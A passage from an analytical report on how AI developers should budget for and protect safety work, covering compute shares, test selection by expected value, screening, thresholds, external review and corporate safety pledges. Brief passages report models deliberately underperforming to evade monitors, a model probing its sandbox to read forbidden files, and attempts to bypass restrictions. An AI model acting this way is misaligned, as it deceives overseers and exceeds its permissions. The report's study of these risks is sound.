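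Gan's model gives some support to fixed shares. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, committing to a share before knowing how well safety research works makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless safety work also advances capability. But Gan's best rules start early, which fits poorly with a trigger at 205 points. ptd cites an estimate that AI will surpass the top human experts at around 210 points, and treats 5 points as one doubling of the danger, so the extra compute would arrive only one doubling before that level. ptd concedes that 25% at that stage is not enough, but defends it as something companies might accept.

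### Does the nuclear comparison work?

ptd takes the 25% from nuclear power, where, by ptd's account, safety often takes 20–30% of a plant's capital costs at the lower bound. The proposal uses the middle of that range. The middle of a set of low estimates is still a low estimate, so even on its own terms the comparison would support 25% as a minimum.

A nuclear plant's capital costs are a poor guide to how much an AI developer should spend on safety, because the plant's owner pays for emergency cooling once and uses it for decades, whereas a developer pays for compute continually. Capital costs also leave out inspectors, operator training and publicly funded safety research.

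Nuclear engineers usually decide which safety systems a plant needs and then add up the cost, so safety's share of spending follows from the design. The AI proposal sets the share first and leaves developers to decide what to buy. The benefit is also harder to predict in AI, because a safety researcher who gets twice as many chips may discover nothing useful, whereas an engineer who adds a second cooling pump has a fair idea of how much safer the plant becomes.

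If the nuclear figures are right, an industry can spend a quarter of its construction costs on safety and still build plants. But we can't infer from them how much risk a developer would remove by devoting a quarter of its compute to safety.

The trigger of 205 also relies on a rough comparison of damage. ptd estimates that Chernobyl, the worst nuclear disaster, caused $700 billion in damage, and that the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which may be the most damaging AI attack so far, caused $3–6 billion. Going from 169 to 205 points would double the danger about seven times, a 150-fold increase that would turn $3–6 billion into roughly $440–880 billion, a range that includes the figure for Chernobyl.

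The calculation relies on a single estimate that a 5-point increase used to correspond to a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete. ptd then assumes that danger doubles too, which it acknowledges is a heavy simplification. A model that can work for twice as long might be no more dangerous if its safeguards hold, or far more dangerous if it crosses a threshold such as being able to copy itself onto other computers. Rounding to the nearest whole number of doublings would put the trigger at 204, but the uncertainty is much larger than one point.

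### Can a developer meet a share without becoming safer?

A fixed share gives a company a reason to relabel work. Training a model to follow instructions could count towards a safety quota even if the product team had already planned to do it.

A high share would at least be easier to check than today's. If Dean and Larsen's 6% auditing error is a share of total compute, a company that reported 25% would be spending at least about 19%. Auditors could therefore confirm a large increase over Anthropic's current share, but not that the company had reached 25%.

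A pledge's size also depends on the date used to calculate it. OpenAI's 2023 pledge covered 20% of the compute it had secured by then. If a company's compute grows fourfold in a year, 20% of the old total is 5% of the new one.

A developer could also meet a compute quota mostly through monitoring. OpenAI's monitors use about 20% as much compute as the models they monitor. If a developer monitored everything it ran at that rate and counted the monitoring as safety compute, it would make up about 17% of the developer's total compute, including the monitors. That could be a sensible use of compute, but it would leave little of a 25% quota for research into why models misbehave.

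A company that measures its safety spending only in compute might repeat automated tests that its model already recognises and neglect a trial with biologists. One solution would be to set separate minimums for staff and compute, and to publish what the money bought.

### How quickly can safety work use more money?

If a developer's research compute grew fourfold in a year and safety's share rose from 6% to 25%, safety compute would grow almost 17-fold. Few teams could plan enough worthwhile experiments in a year to use that much compute.

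At Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending rate of nearly $10 billion, 25% of its compute would cost about $2.5 billion per quarter. Divided among the 119 safety staff in the Glass.ai count, this comes to $21 million per person per quarter. With three times as many people, it would still be $7 million each. The same money would pay for about 15 million median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's cyber range, which is more than anyone needs.

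Hiring takes time too. If the number of qualified people hardly changes in a year, a developer that doubles its hiring budget will mostly raise salaries or take staff from other safety teams. AI models could ease this shortage by running experiments, but people would still have to decide which results to trust.

Gan's race model includes diminishing returns to safety compute. Half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. Raising that share from 5% to 25% therefore makes safety knowledge grow only about 62% faster. Gan assumed this relationship and didn't measure it, but some diminishing returns seem likely because teams usually run their most promising experiments first.

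These limits are a good reason to increase a budget in stages. They do little to justify keeping it at its current level, because a developer can start training staff and building test environments before it needs them.

### Deciding without a reliable formula

Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to find the probabilities their model needs. For an AI developer, the rarest and largest losses can determine how much to spend. Suppose the product in the first example also has a 0.001% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and that testing reduces this chance in the same way. The expected loss rises from $20 million to $30 million, and the best spending rises from $3.5 million to $4.5 million. If the chance is 0.1%, the best spending is $31 million, but no test programme can reliably distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.001% chance.

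The people who choose a formula's inputs can also become too confident in its result. A safety team could justify almost any budget by including an extreme scenario, and a finance director could justify spending almost nothing by leaving it out.

A developer with poor data still has to set a safety budget, and if it refuses to estimate its risks, it will probably add a little to last year's. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, New York Fed economist Lashkari praises that paper's analysis as bold and argues that a lack of data is no reason to abandon important problems.

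A range of loss estimates can help a company set its budget even when nobody trusts the middle one. Suppose the company thinks its expected loss is equally likely to be $2 million, $20 million or $200 million. If it budgets for the middle estimate, it spends $3.5 million. That leaves it about $2 million worse off than the ideal budget would if the true figure is $2 million, and about $21 million worse off if it is $200 million. The best single budget is based on the average of the three estimates, $74 million, and comes to $7.6 million, more than twice the budget for the middle estimate. Uncertainty about the size of the loss is therefore a reason to spend more, provided the money would reduce the risk.

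The company can also apply the marginal rule to its most recent spending without knowing the whole curve. If the last $1 million of testing found two faults, each with a 5% chance of causing a $50 million loss, fixing them saves $5 million on average, so another round is probably worth paying for. A round that finds nothing is harder to interpret.

Setting thresholds for extra spending avoids some of the argument about exact amounts. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour preparations that cost little if a danger never appears. They suggest deciding in advance when automated AI research would pose severe risks. If the research passed that point, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. A developer could take a similar approach internally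 by agreeing which test results would trigger a larger budget, and by keeping staff and test environments ready to use it.

The marginal rule can also show how much risk a given budget would have to remove. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, raising safety from about 4% to 25% of all compute would cost roughly $8.4 billion a year. If a disaster would do $700 billion of damage, the extra spending would have to lower its yearly probability by 1.2 percentage points to break even. If Anthropic expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the required reduction would be 12 points, which is possible only if the yearly risk is already at least 12%.

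## How should a limited testing budget be divided?

A test is worth paying for only if some possible result would change a decision. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026), following Ronald Howard's information value theory, defines the value of information as the expected payoff of the best action after seeing the result, minus the expected payoff of the best action without it. If every possible result leads to the same action, the value is zero, so a developer that would release its model whatever the test found gains nothing by running it, however accurate the test is.

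For a safety test, a simple version of the formula is

*p* × *L* × *d* − *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the model has a certain fault, *L* is the loss the fault would cause, *d* is the chance that the test finds it, and *c* is the cost of the test. The formula assumes that the company fixes every fault it finds and that fixing costs nothing.

### Three tests and $1.2 million

Suppose a developer has $1.2 million to spend and can choose among three tests.

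| Test | Probability of the fault | Loss | Chance of finding it | Cost | Expected loss averted | Averted per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $20 million | 80% | $0.2 million | $1.6 million | 8 |
| B | 1% | $500 million | 50% | $1 million | $2.5 million | 2.5 |
| C | 30% | $1 million | 90% | $0.15 million | $0.27 million | 1.8 |

Tests A and B use up the budget and avert an expected $4.1 million in losses. Test C would also save more than it costs, so the safety team has a reasonable case for another $150,000.

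The choice changes if the company counts only the losses it would bear. If it would pay a fifth of the $500 million, test B averts only 50 cents of the company's losses per dollar spent, so the company drops it. It then runs A and C for $350,000 and leaves $850,000 unspent. When everyone's losses are counted, these two tests avert $1.87 million instead of $4.1 million.

The 1% estimate for test B is probably the least reliable number in the table. B breaks even at 0.4% and ranks below C at anything under 0.72%. Few developers could say confidently whether a rare disaster has a 0.3% or a 1% chance of happening. A team that wants to fund B would do better to show managers the break-even point than to defend a single guess.

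Ranking tests by return per dollar can also give the wrong answer, because a company usually can't buy part of a test. With $1.15 million, it couldn't afford both A and B. Working down the ranking, it would pick A and C, which avert $1.87 million, although B and C would avert $2.77 million.

A test's value also depends on repair costs and false alarms. If it cost $1.2 million to fix the fault that test C detects, the company would rather accept the $1 million loss, and the test would be worth nothing to it. If test A wrongly flagged 10% of the models that don't have the fault it detects, and each false alarm caused a delay costing $3 million, its net benefit would fall from $1.4 million to about $1.1 million.

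### Cheap tests first

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, discuss how much testing a regulator can reasonably demand under European law. They compare what a test reveals about a risk with the burden it puts on the developer. If two tests are equally informative, the developer should have to run only the less burdensome one. They suggest starting with cheap methods, such as multiple-choice questions, and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying.

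Their example uses three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval shows the model the specific code that contains planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but a model that succeeds may still fail without it. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions, but running it requires setting up several systems. CyberGym covers the most flaws and gives the strongest statistical evidence, but it appears to be the most expensive.

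A screen can save a lot of money even if it makes mistakes. Suppose a $20,000 screen correctly clears 90% of the models without fault B but wrongly clears 20% of those with it. The company then runs the $1 million test only on the roughly 11% of models that the screen doesn't clear. The average cost per model falls from $1 million to $127,000, while the expected loss averted falls only from $2.5 million to $2 million. The company must still be able to find the full $1 million when a model needs the test. With these numbers, screening is worthwhile unless the screen wrongly clears more than about 35% of the models with fault B.

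The main danger is that the screen underestimates what the model can do. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on biology, the model's refusals lowered some scores, so the company took several results from an earlier version without safeguards, which still refused occasionally. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught.

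*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) recommends using game theory to examine safety arguments that rely on evaluations. Screening is worth examining this way because a model that recognises the screen could avoid the harder test by deliberately doing badly on the easy one. A developer can partly guard against this by running the full test on a few randomly chosen snapshots that the screen has cleared. These checks would also help the developer estimate how often the screen is wrong, although a company with only a few models a year would learn slowly.

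A screen also stops saving money once nearly every new model does well on it. Astra had already scored 100% on ExploitBench, so first asking it to exploit flaws the tester had pointed out would be of little use.

### Fuller testing above a threshold

Developers often use capability thresholds to decide when cheap tests are no longer enough. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold that flags when a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Google DeepMind (2025) later expanded its risk assessments, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

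The alert has to be set well below the dangerous level. If the relevant score doubles every four months and the company tests every two months, the score can rise by 41% between tests, so the company would need to set the alert at about 70% of the dangerous level, or lower if the test tends to understate models' abilities.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines thresholds with screening. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with levels it set in advance. Some of these tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. To decide whether it has, OpenAI also considers red-teaming by human experts and expensive outside evaluations. It treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools or prompts may bring out more. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*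 adds that the company uses automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements and has experts carry out "deep dives".

A developer can also assume that a model is dangerous and skip some of the testing. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic says that once the safeguards required above a threshold are in place, it matters less whether a model has really crossed it.

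### Reusing results for similar models

A developer can decide which tests to skip by considering how useful their results would be, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. It ran only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons because it judged that the model did not go beyond the earlier Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic writes in the system card that uplift trials of such models are "unlikely to produce results that would change the risk assessment".

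That judgement was less certain than it sounds. On the automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. Anthropic relied partly on a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other. Three runs are not much evidence, and both Opus 5 runs used an early snapshot of the model.

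The skipped trials may have been worth more than the system card implies, because they might also have changed a decision. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of protection against weapons misuse as the weaker Opus 4.8, but it had placed wider restrictions on biology research with Mythos 5. If trials had shown Opus 5 to be as useful to an attacker as Mythos 5, Anthropic might have applied the wider restrictions to both.

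Small differences in automated scores are unreliable. In July, Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology test and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the test's software for its September models, Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55.

For Mythos 5.1, which does push the frontier, Anthropic paid for expert red-teaming and uplift trials. It also ran an exercise in which five biologists, each working with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. A test's value depends on what it might have shown when the company decided to run it, so the money wasn't necessarily wasted even though Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for the public version. Human tests don't always give clear results, though. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a score of zero.

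Reusing earlier test results is riskier for behaviour than for abilities. Anthropic said in June that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier but posed a higher alignment risk than earlier Sonnet models, though still a very low one. A developer should therefore repeat its behavioural tests, many of which are automated and fairly cheap, even for modest updates.

Small changes can also add up. If five releases are each 10% more capable than the one before, the fifth is 61% more capable than the model the company tested. The company should compare each new model with the last one it tested fully, not the last one it released. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) limits the problem by requiring a report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. The policy lets Anthropic analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

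### Testing, safeguards, monitoring and staff

Testing before release competes for money with safeguards, monitoring after release and governance staff.

| Spending | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The damage would be hard to undo | Testers mostly find what they look for |
| Safeguards, such as classifiers | The company can describe the dangerous requests in advance | They block some harmless requests, and attackers look for ways round them |
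| Monitoring after release | Faults are rare or appear only in real use | The response may come too late |
| Governance staff | Findings are waiting for someone to act on them | They achieve little without authority |

The company can't add up the benefits of these measures, because they often protect against the same fault. Without test A, the expected loss from the fault it targets is $2 million, so monitoring that halves the loss saves $1 million. Once the company has run test A and fixed what it found, the expected loss is $0.4 million, and the same monitoring saves only $0.2 million.

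Monitoring is probably better than testing for very rare faults that do limited damage. Anthropic caught Opus 5 trying to bypass restrictions or access services without permission in fewer than 0.01% of the internal completions (model outputs) it monitored. Ordinary use quickly supplies the tens of thousands of examples needed to measure a rate that low. OpenAI also thinks monitoring after release deals with many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, better than testing before release. For a fault like B, monitoring may detect the attack only after much of the damage is done, so testing and safeguards should come first.

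Tests have little value unless someone can act on the results. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as what the decision-maker would gain by using it as well as possible, so anyone who uses it less well gains less. If managers act on only a quarter of the faults that testers find, test A averts $0.4 million in losses and still pays for itself, but test B averts $0.63 million, which is less than it costs.

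If the company instead spent $150,000, the price of test C, on a person who got managers to act on three quarters of the findings, tests A and B would avert about $2 million more. That is over seven times what test C would avert even if managers acted on all its findings. But this person would need the authority to hold back a release, so the expense to the company would go beyond a salary. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for both approving releases and ensuring that the safety policy has enough resources.

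Some evidence suggests that getting problems fixed can be harder than finding them. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examines one firm's deployment, in which evaluators produced findings every two weeks for five months while the firm updated its live system only three times. This suggests that the firm had enough information but too little capacity to make repairs, although it may have preferred to bundle its changes. If repair capacity was the bottleneck, adding an engineer would have helped more than testing more often.

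### In-house and external testing

| | In-house | External |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Salaries all year, including between releases | Evaluators' time, plus the developer's staff who support them |
| Access | Snapshots, unguarded versions and the model's internal activity | Whatever the developer allows |
| Speed | Can begin during training | Begins when the developer provides a model and access works |
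| Independence | Low | Higher, but depends on who pays and who can block the report |

At the pay assumed earlier, two weeks of work by four external evaluators costs $40,000, while the same time from four of a frontier developer's own staff costs $160,000. The difference comes entirely from those assumptions, and the external team may need several days to learn the developer's systems. A developer that tests a new snapshot every week will usually find it easier to do so in-house. External evaluators are more useful when the result could decide a release or when the developer's own staff have a strong stake in it.

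External evaluators can also find things the developer missed. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox and read files it wasn't supposed to reach, an incident Anthropic rated low severity. METR tested how much the same model could speed up AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's. That result probably changed little inside the company, but it gives outsiders a better reason to believe the company's assessment.

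Fully independent reviewers are hard to find. For reviews of its risk reports, Anthropic rules out organisations with a financial interest in the company and reviewers with close personal relationships there. It also says reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The income rule is a good one, but it leaves fewer reviewers to choose from because AI developers are the obvious customers for this work.

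Timing also affects how useful an external review is. Anthropic sends its report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days. The review may arrive too late to affect the decisions in the report, though it can still influence later ones. Anthropic says it will try to schedule the external review before the board's review. Evaluators who work inside a developer for months may avoid some of this delay because they already have access when a new model arrives.

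### A minimum programme for a ten-person developer

Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden of testing against the developer's size. A small developer can't pay for everything described above, but its model may still do a lot of harm if many people use it or if anyone can download it. For a firm that adapts an open-weight model, a reasonable minimum would be:

1. Give one person the authority to stop a release and half a day a week for safety work. Choose someone other than the person who promised the launch date.
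2. Write a page listing the worst plausible harms and the test results that would stop a release. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST is free and provides a structure. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has useful headings on responsibilities, testing and monitoring, but it describes a hypothetical frontier developer, so a small firm should leave out most of the detail.
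3. Run the same automated tests on the original model and the adapted one, because extra training can weaken a model's refusals. AISI's Inspect is free software for running evaluations, and garak, another free tool, tries known jailbreaks and prompt injections.
4. Ask two colleagues who didn't build the product to spend a day trying to make it misbehave.
5. Keep logs, give users a way to report problems, and make sure the firm can quickly switch back to the previous version. Add every confirmed failure to the tests.
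6. Get outside help before releasing a model specialised in biology or hacking, or a product for children. A firm that can't afford this should at least not publish the model's files, since it can't recall them once people have downloaded them.

This costs about $45,000, only about 3% of what the firm spends on staff, assuming each person costs $3,000 a week. Three weeks of initial work cost $9,000. Six releases a year, each with a week of staff time and $500 of computing, cost $21,000. The half-day a week adds about $15,000.

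### A minimum programme for a deployer

A travel agency has to leave weapons and hacking tests to its provider, so its own money is best spent testing for mistakes its chatbot could make with customers. Limiting what the chatbot can do may be cheaper than any test. For instance, if a person has to approve every refund above $100, a single wrong answer can't cost the agency much.

The agency should then collect about 300 real customer questions, including difficult ones about refunds and cancellations, and check the chatbot's answers against the agency's rules. At a cent per reply, the answers cost $3, and checking them at two minutes each takes ten hours. If all 300 are correct, the error rate on similar questions is probably below 1%.

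After launch, an employee can read 50 randomly chosen conversations a week in under two hours. That employee should be able to switch the chatbot off without waiting for a manager. NIST's framework is also useful, mainly as a checklist of who is responsible for what.

The agency should ask its provider to announce model changes in advance and should repeat the 300 questions before switching. Employees then need to read only the answers that have changed in substance. If the provider doesn't announce changes, the agency can run 30 of the questions every morning. A new fault that affects one answer in ten would show up on the first morning about 96% of the time.

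## Can a company's own commitments protect safety resources?

A developer's own commitments have protected safety work from modest pressure, such as a launch planned for the same week. There is much less evidence that they survive heavy pressure, because a company can usually rewrite its own promises, and outsiders often can't tell when it breaks them.

In the two-company game described earlier, a company that had promised to test gained 3 by skipping the tests if its rival tested, and 2 if its rival skipped too. Suppose breaking the promise also costs the company 4 in fines, lost staff or lost customers. Keeping the promise is now more profitable whatever the rival does. But if outsiders discover only half of all broken promises, the expected cost falls to 2, and a company whose rival tests would gain by skipping. The penalty would have to be above 6 to make testing more profitable again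 whatever the rival does.

Developers mostly use four kinds of protection, which differ in how easily someone can override them and how easily outsiders can see a breach.

| Protection | What it protects | Who can override it | Can outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved share of compute | Chips, but not staff or time | Whoever allocates the chips | Only with access to usage records |
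| Release gate | Time before a launch | The executives who approve releases, or whoever can rewrite the rule | Partly, because the launch is public but the test results may not be |
| Safety team with its own budget and reporting line | Staff, and any compute in the budget | The chief executive, or whoever sets the budget | They may notice if the team closes, but rarely if it gets too little |
| Board oversight | Whatever the directors choose to defend | Whoever can replace the directors | Rarely, because boards meet in private |

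Release gates have the best record so far. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei that the soon-to-launch Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that rivals were rushing to release their own models and that Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at over $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway. They delayed the release by almost a week and found the model less dangerous than feared, so Anthropic released it. OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases, though, the company's leaders could have decided otherwise, so we can't tell how much the written rule mattered.

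Outsiders may hear of a missed deadline only if the company reports it. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its policy. Anthropic (2026) says it then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The explanation is reasonable, but an outside regulator might have asked the company to hire more testers instead.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

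In July 2023, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company said in its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other groups. Fortune (2024) then reported that OpenAI had never allocated the promised compute to the team, citing about six anonymous people familiar with its work. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more closely with the rest of its research. Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do on safety.

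The pledge's wording would make a breach hard to prove. OpenAI dedicated the compute to a problem rather than to one team and said it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could count work done elsewhere in the company. It also didn't say how it would spread the compute over the four years. Since the period doesn't end until July 2027, OpenAI could have answered any complaint in 2024 by saying that most of the compute was still to come.

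The size of the pledge is just as unclear. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in July 2023, the pledge could mean 20 units in each of the four years, or 20 units in total, which averages 5 a year. If the company's compute then tripled every year, it would have 2,700 units a year by July 2026, and even 20 units would be only 0.7% of that. OpenAI may well use a larger share for safety today, but it hasn't published the figures that would show whether it does.

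No later report appears to say how much compute the team received. The states' lawsuits of October 2026, which cite the pledge, might make the company's internal records public. No court has yet ruled on the allegation that OpenAI broke the pledge.

### When a rival releases a risky model

Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor is less careful. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the overall risk of severe harm didn't rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

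Such a clause has a sensible rationale. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI's strict safeguards prevent less harm while still blocking some legitimate customers. But small increases in risk can add up. Suppose the rival's model leads to 1,000 serious attacks a year, and four other developers then relax their safeguards one after another, each raising the current total by 5%. Each might reasonably call its own increase small, but together they raise the total to about 1,216 attacks a year.

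OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is the most useful of its conditions, because it gives outsiders a chance to object. Outsiders would still have to rely largely on OpenAI's judgement that the extra risk was small.

Anthropic's scaling policy had a similar clause, which the company widened over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Under the first version, from 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said that in such a case it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

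A competitor clause can also strengthen safeguards. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and can introduce them at a similar cost. This should help cheap improvements spread between developers, but the cost condition makes the promise less useful for protecting an expensive programme.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

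Until February 2026, Anthropic described its scaling policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless protections kept the risk acceptable. This helped protect safety resources because the next model would have to wait if its safeguards weren't ready, so a manager who wanted to launch on time had a reason to give the safeguards team more engineers.

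Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment. Anthropic divided its former promises into plans it intends to carry out whatever its rivals do, and recommendations for the whole industry. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

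Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. But it moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop foreign governments from stealing its models, into the recommendations. It also promised regular risk reports, which Williams and Freund consider a gain because the reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

The company justified the change mainly by arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Gan's race model partly supports this argument, since one company's restraint achieves much less in the model than a common rule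 does.

Anthropic also argued that the old rule discouraged honest testing, because finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Events that month suggest this was a real problem. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, set at the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one. The timing doesn't prove that the company moved the threshold to avoid crossing it, and Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. But a threshold gives little protection if the company can raise it just as its models approach it.

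Critics objected that Anthropic had taken back a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and barriers to release, and would rely on arguments it found reasonable itself. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, had replied to such complaints in advance in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He acknowledged that readers could easily have got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

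A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an older description of such policies, which said developers would delay a model if necessary to get safeguards ready in time. The commenter thought it would be odd if this had secretly meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

Williams and Freund started out fairly negative and became more positive. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest weak commitment to a strong one that the company would not keep. But they worry that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest it could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap, which would protect safety resources more directly than any other proposal in this debate.

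As critics say, Anthropic gave up its clearest promise to put safety before speed. But that promise may not have been a good guide to what the company would do. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of its lead of several months. Most of that delay came after the company dropped the pause commitment.

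### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced several voluntary measures:

- **Later training.** Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and the company may extend it.
- **No general release for now.** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
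- **A 14-day wait.** After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment.
- **More safety staff.** Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely. It was moving over 100 more, including several senior leaders.

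Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Once Anthropic has cleared a model for internal use, the 14-day wait doesn't apply to security, alignment and safety research, so safety staff could get the best tools before their colleagues.

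Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He doesn't want to stop developing AI altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

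The six-week training delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the company can use what it learns when training begins.

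The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the same model suggests it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Both estimates are medians of wide ranges.

Six weeks could still be useful for safety even if the rest of the industry hardly slows down. Engineers can fix training data much more easily before a run than after it, and testers get more time to prepare. The AI Futures Project's estimate covers how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, but not how much safer the resulting model might be.

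Outsiders can't check much of this. As techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and the company decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety research for the exemption from the 14-day rule. Evaluators working inside the company could check some of these claims, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that developers have given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision because these evaluators lack the serious government penalties that bank regulators can rely on.

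Investors don't seem to have minded the announcement. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares closed 15.9% higher that day. But according to techtrenches.dev, index funds had to buy the shares at the same time, so the rise doesn't show that the market rewards caution. The delay also wasn't entirely new to investors, since Anthropic had mentioned it in its October prospectus.

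### A separate team or safety work in every team?

Elon Musk has argued that everyone at xAI is responsible for safety and that a separate safety department would have no power and would exist mainly to reassure outsiders. Anthropic makes a milder version of this argument. It has a large separate safety staff but says safety is also part of all its key teams.

This view has some merit, because the people who build a training environment are often best placed to notice that it rewards cheating. A separate team can also fail to get the chips it expected despite having a famous leader and a public pledge, as happened to OpenAI's superalignment team.

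When safety work is spread across all staff, it competes with each person's other tasks. Suppose 100 engineers are each supposed to spend 10% of their time on safety, the equivalent of ten full-time staff. If they drop this work during launches, and launches take up six of every twelve weeks, the company gets half of it. The lost time won't appear in any budget. A separate team of ten can keep working through launches. If the company wants to halve that team, a manager has to make the decision and explain it to the people who lose their jobs.

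xAI provides little evidence that Musk's approach works. Grok's own safety team was tiny for most of 2025, and xAI has published no record of how much safety work everyone else did. The scandal over Grok's images is what one would expect if the answer was very little, although a larger team without real authority might not have prevented it either.

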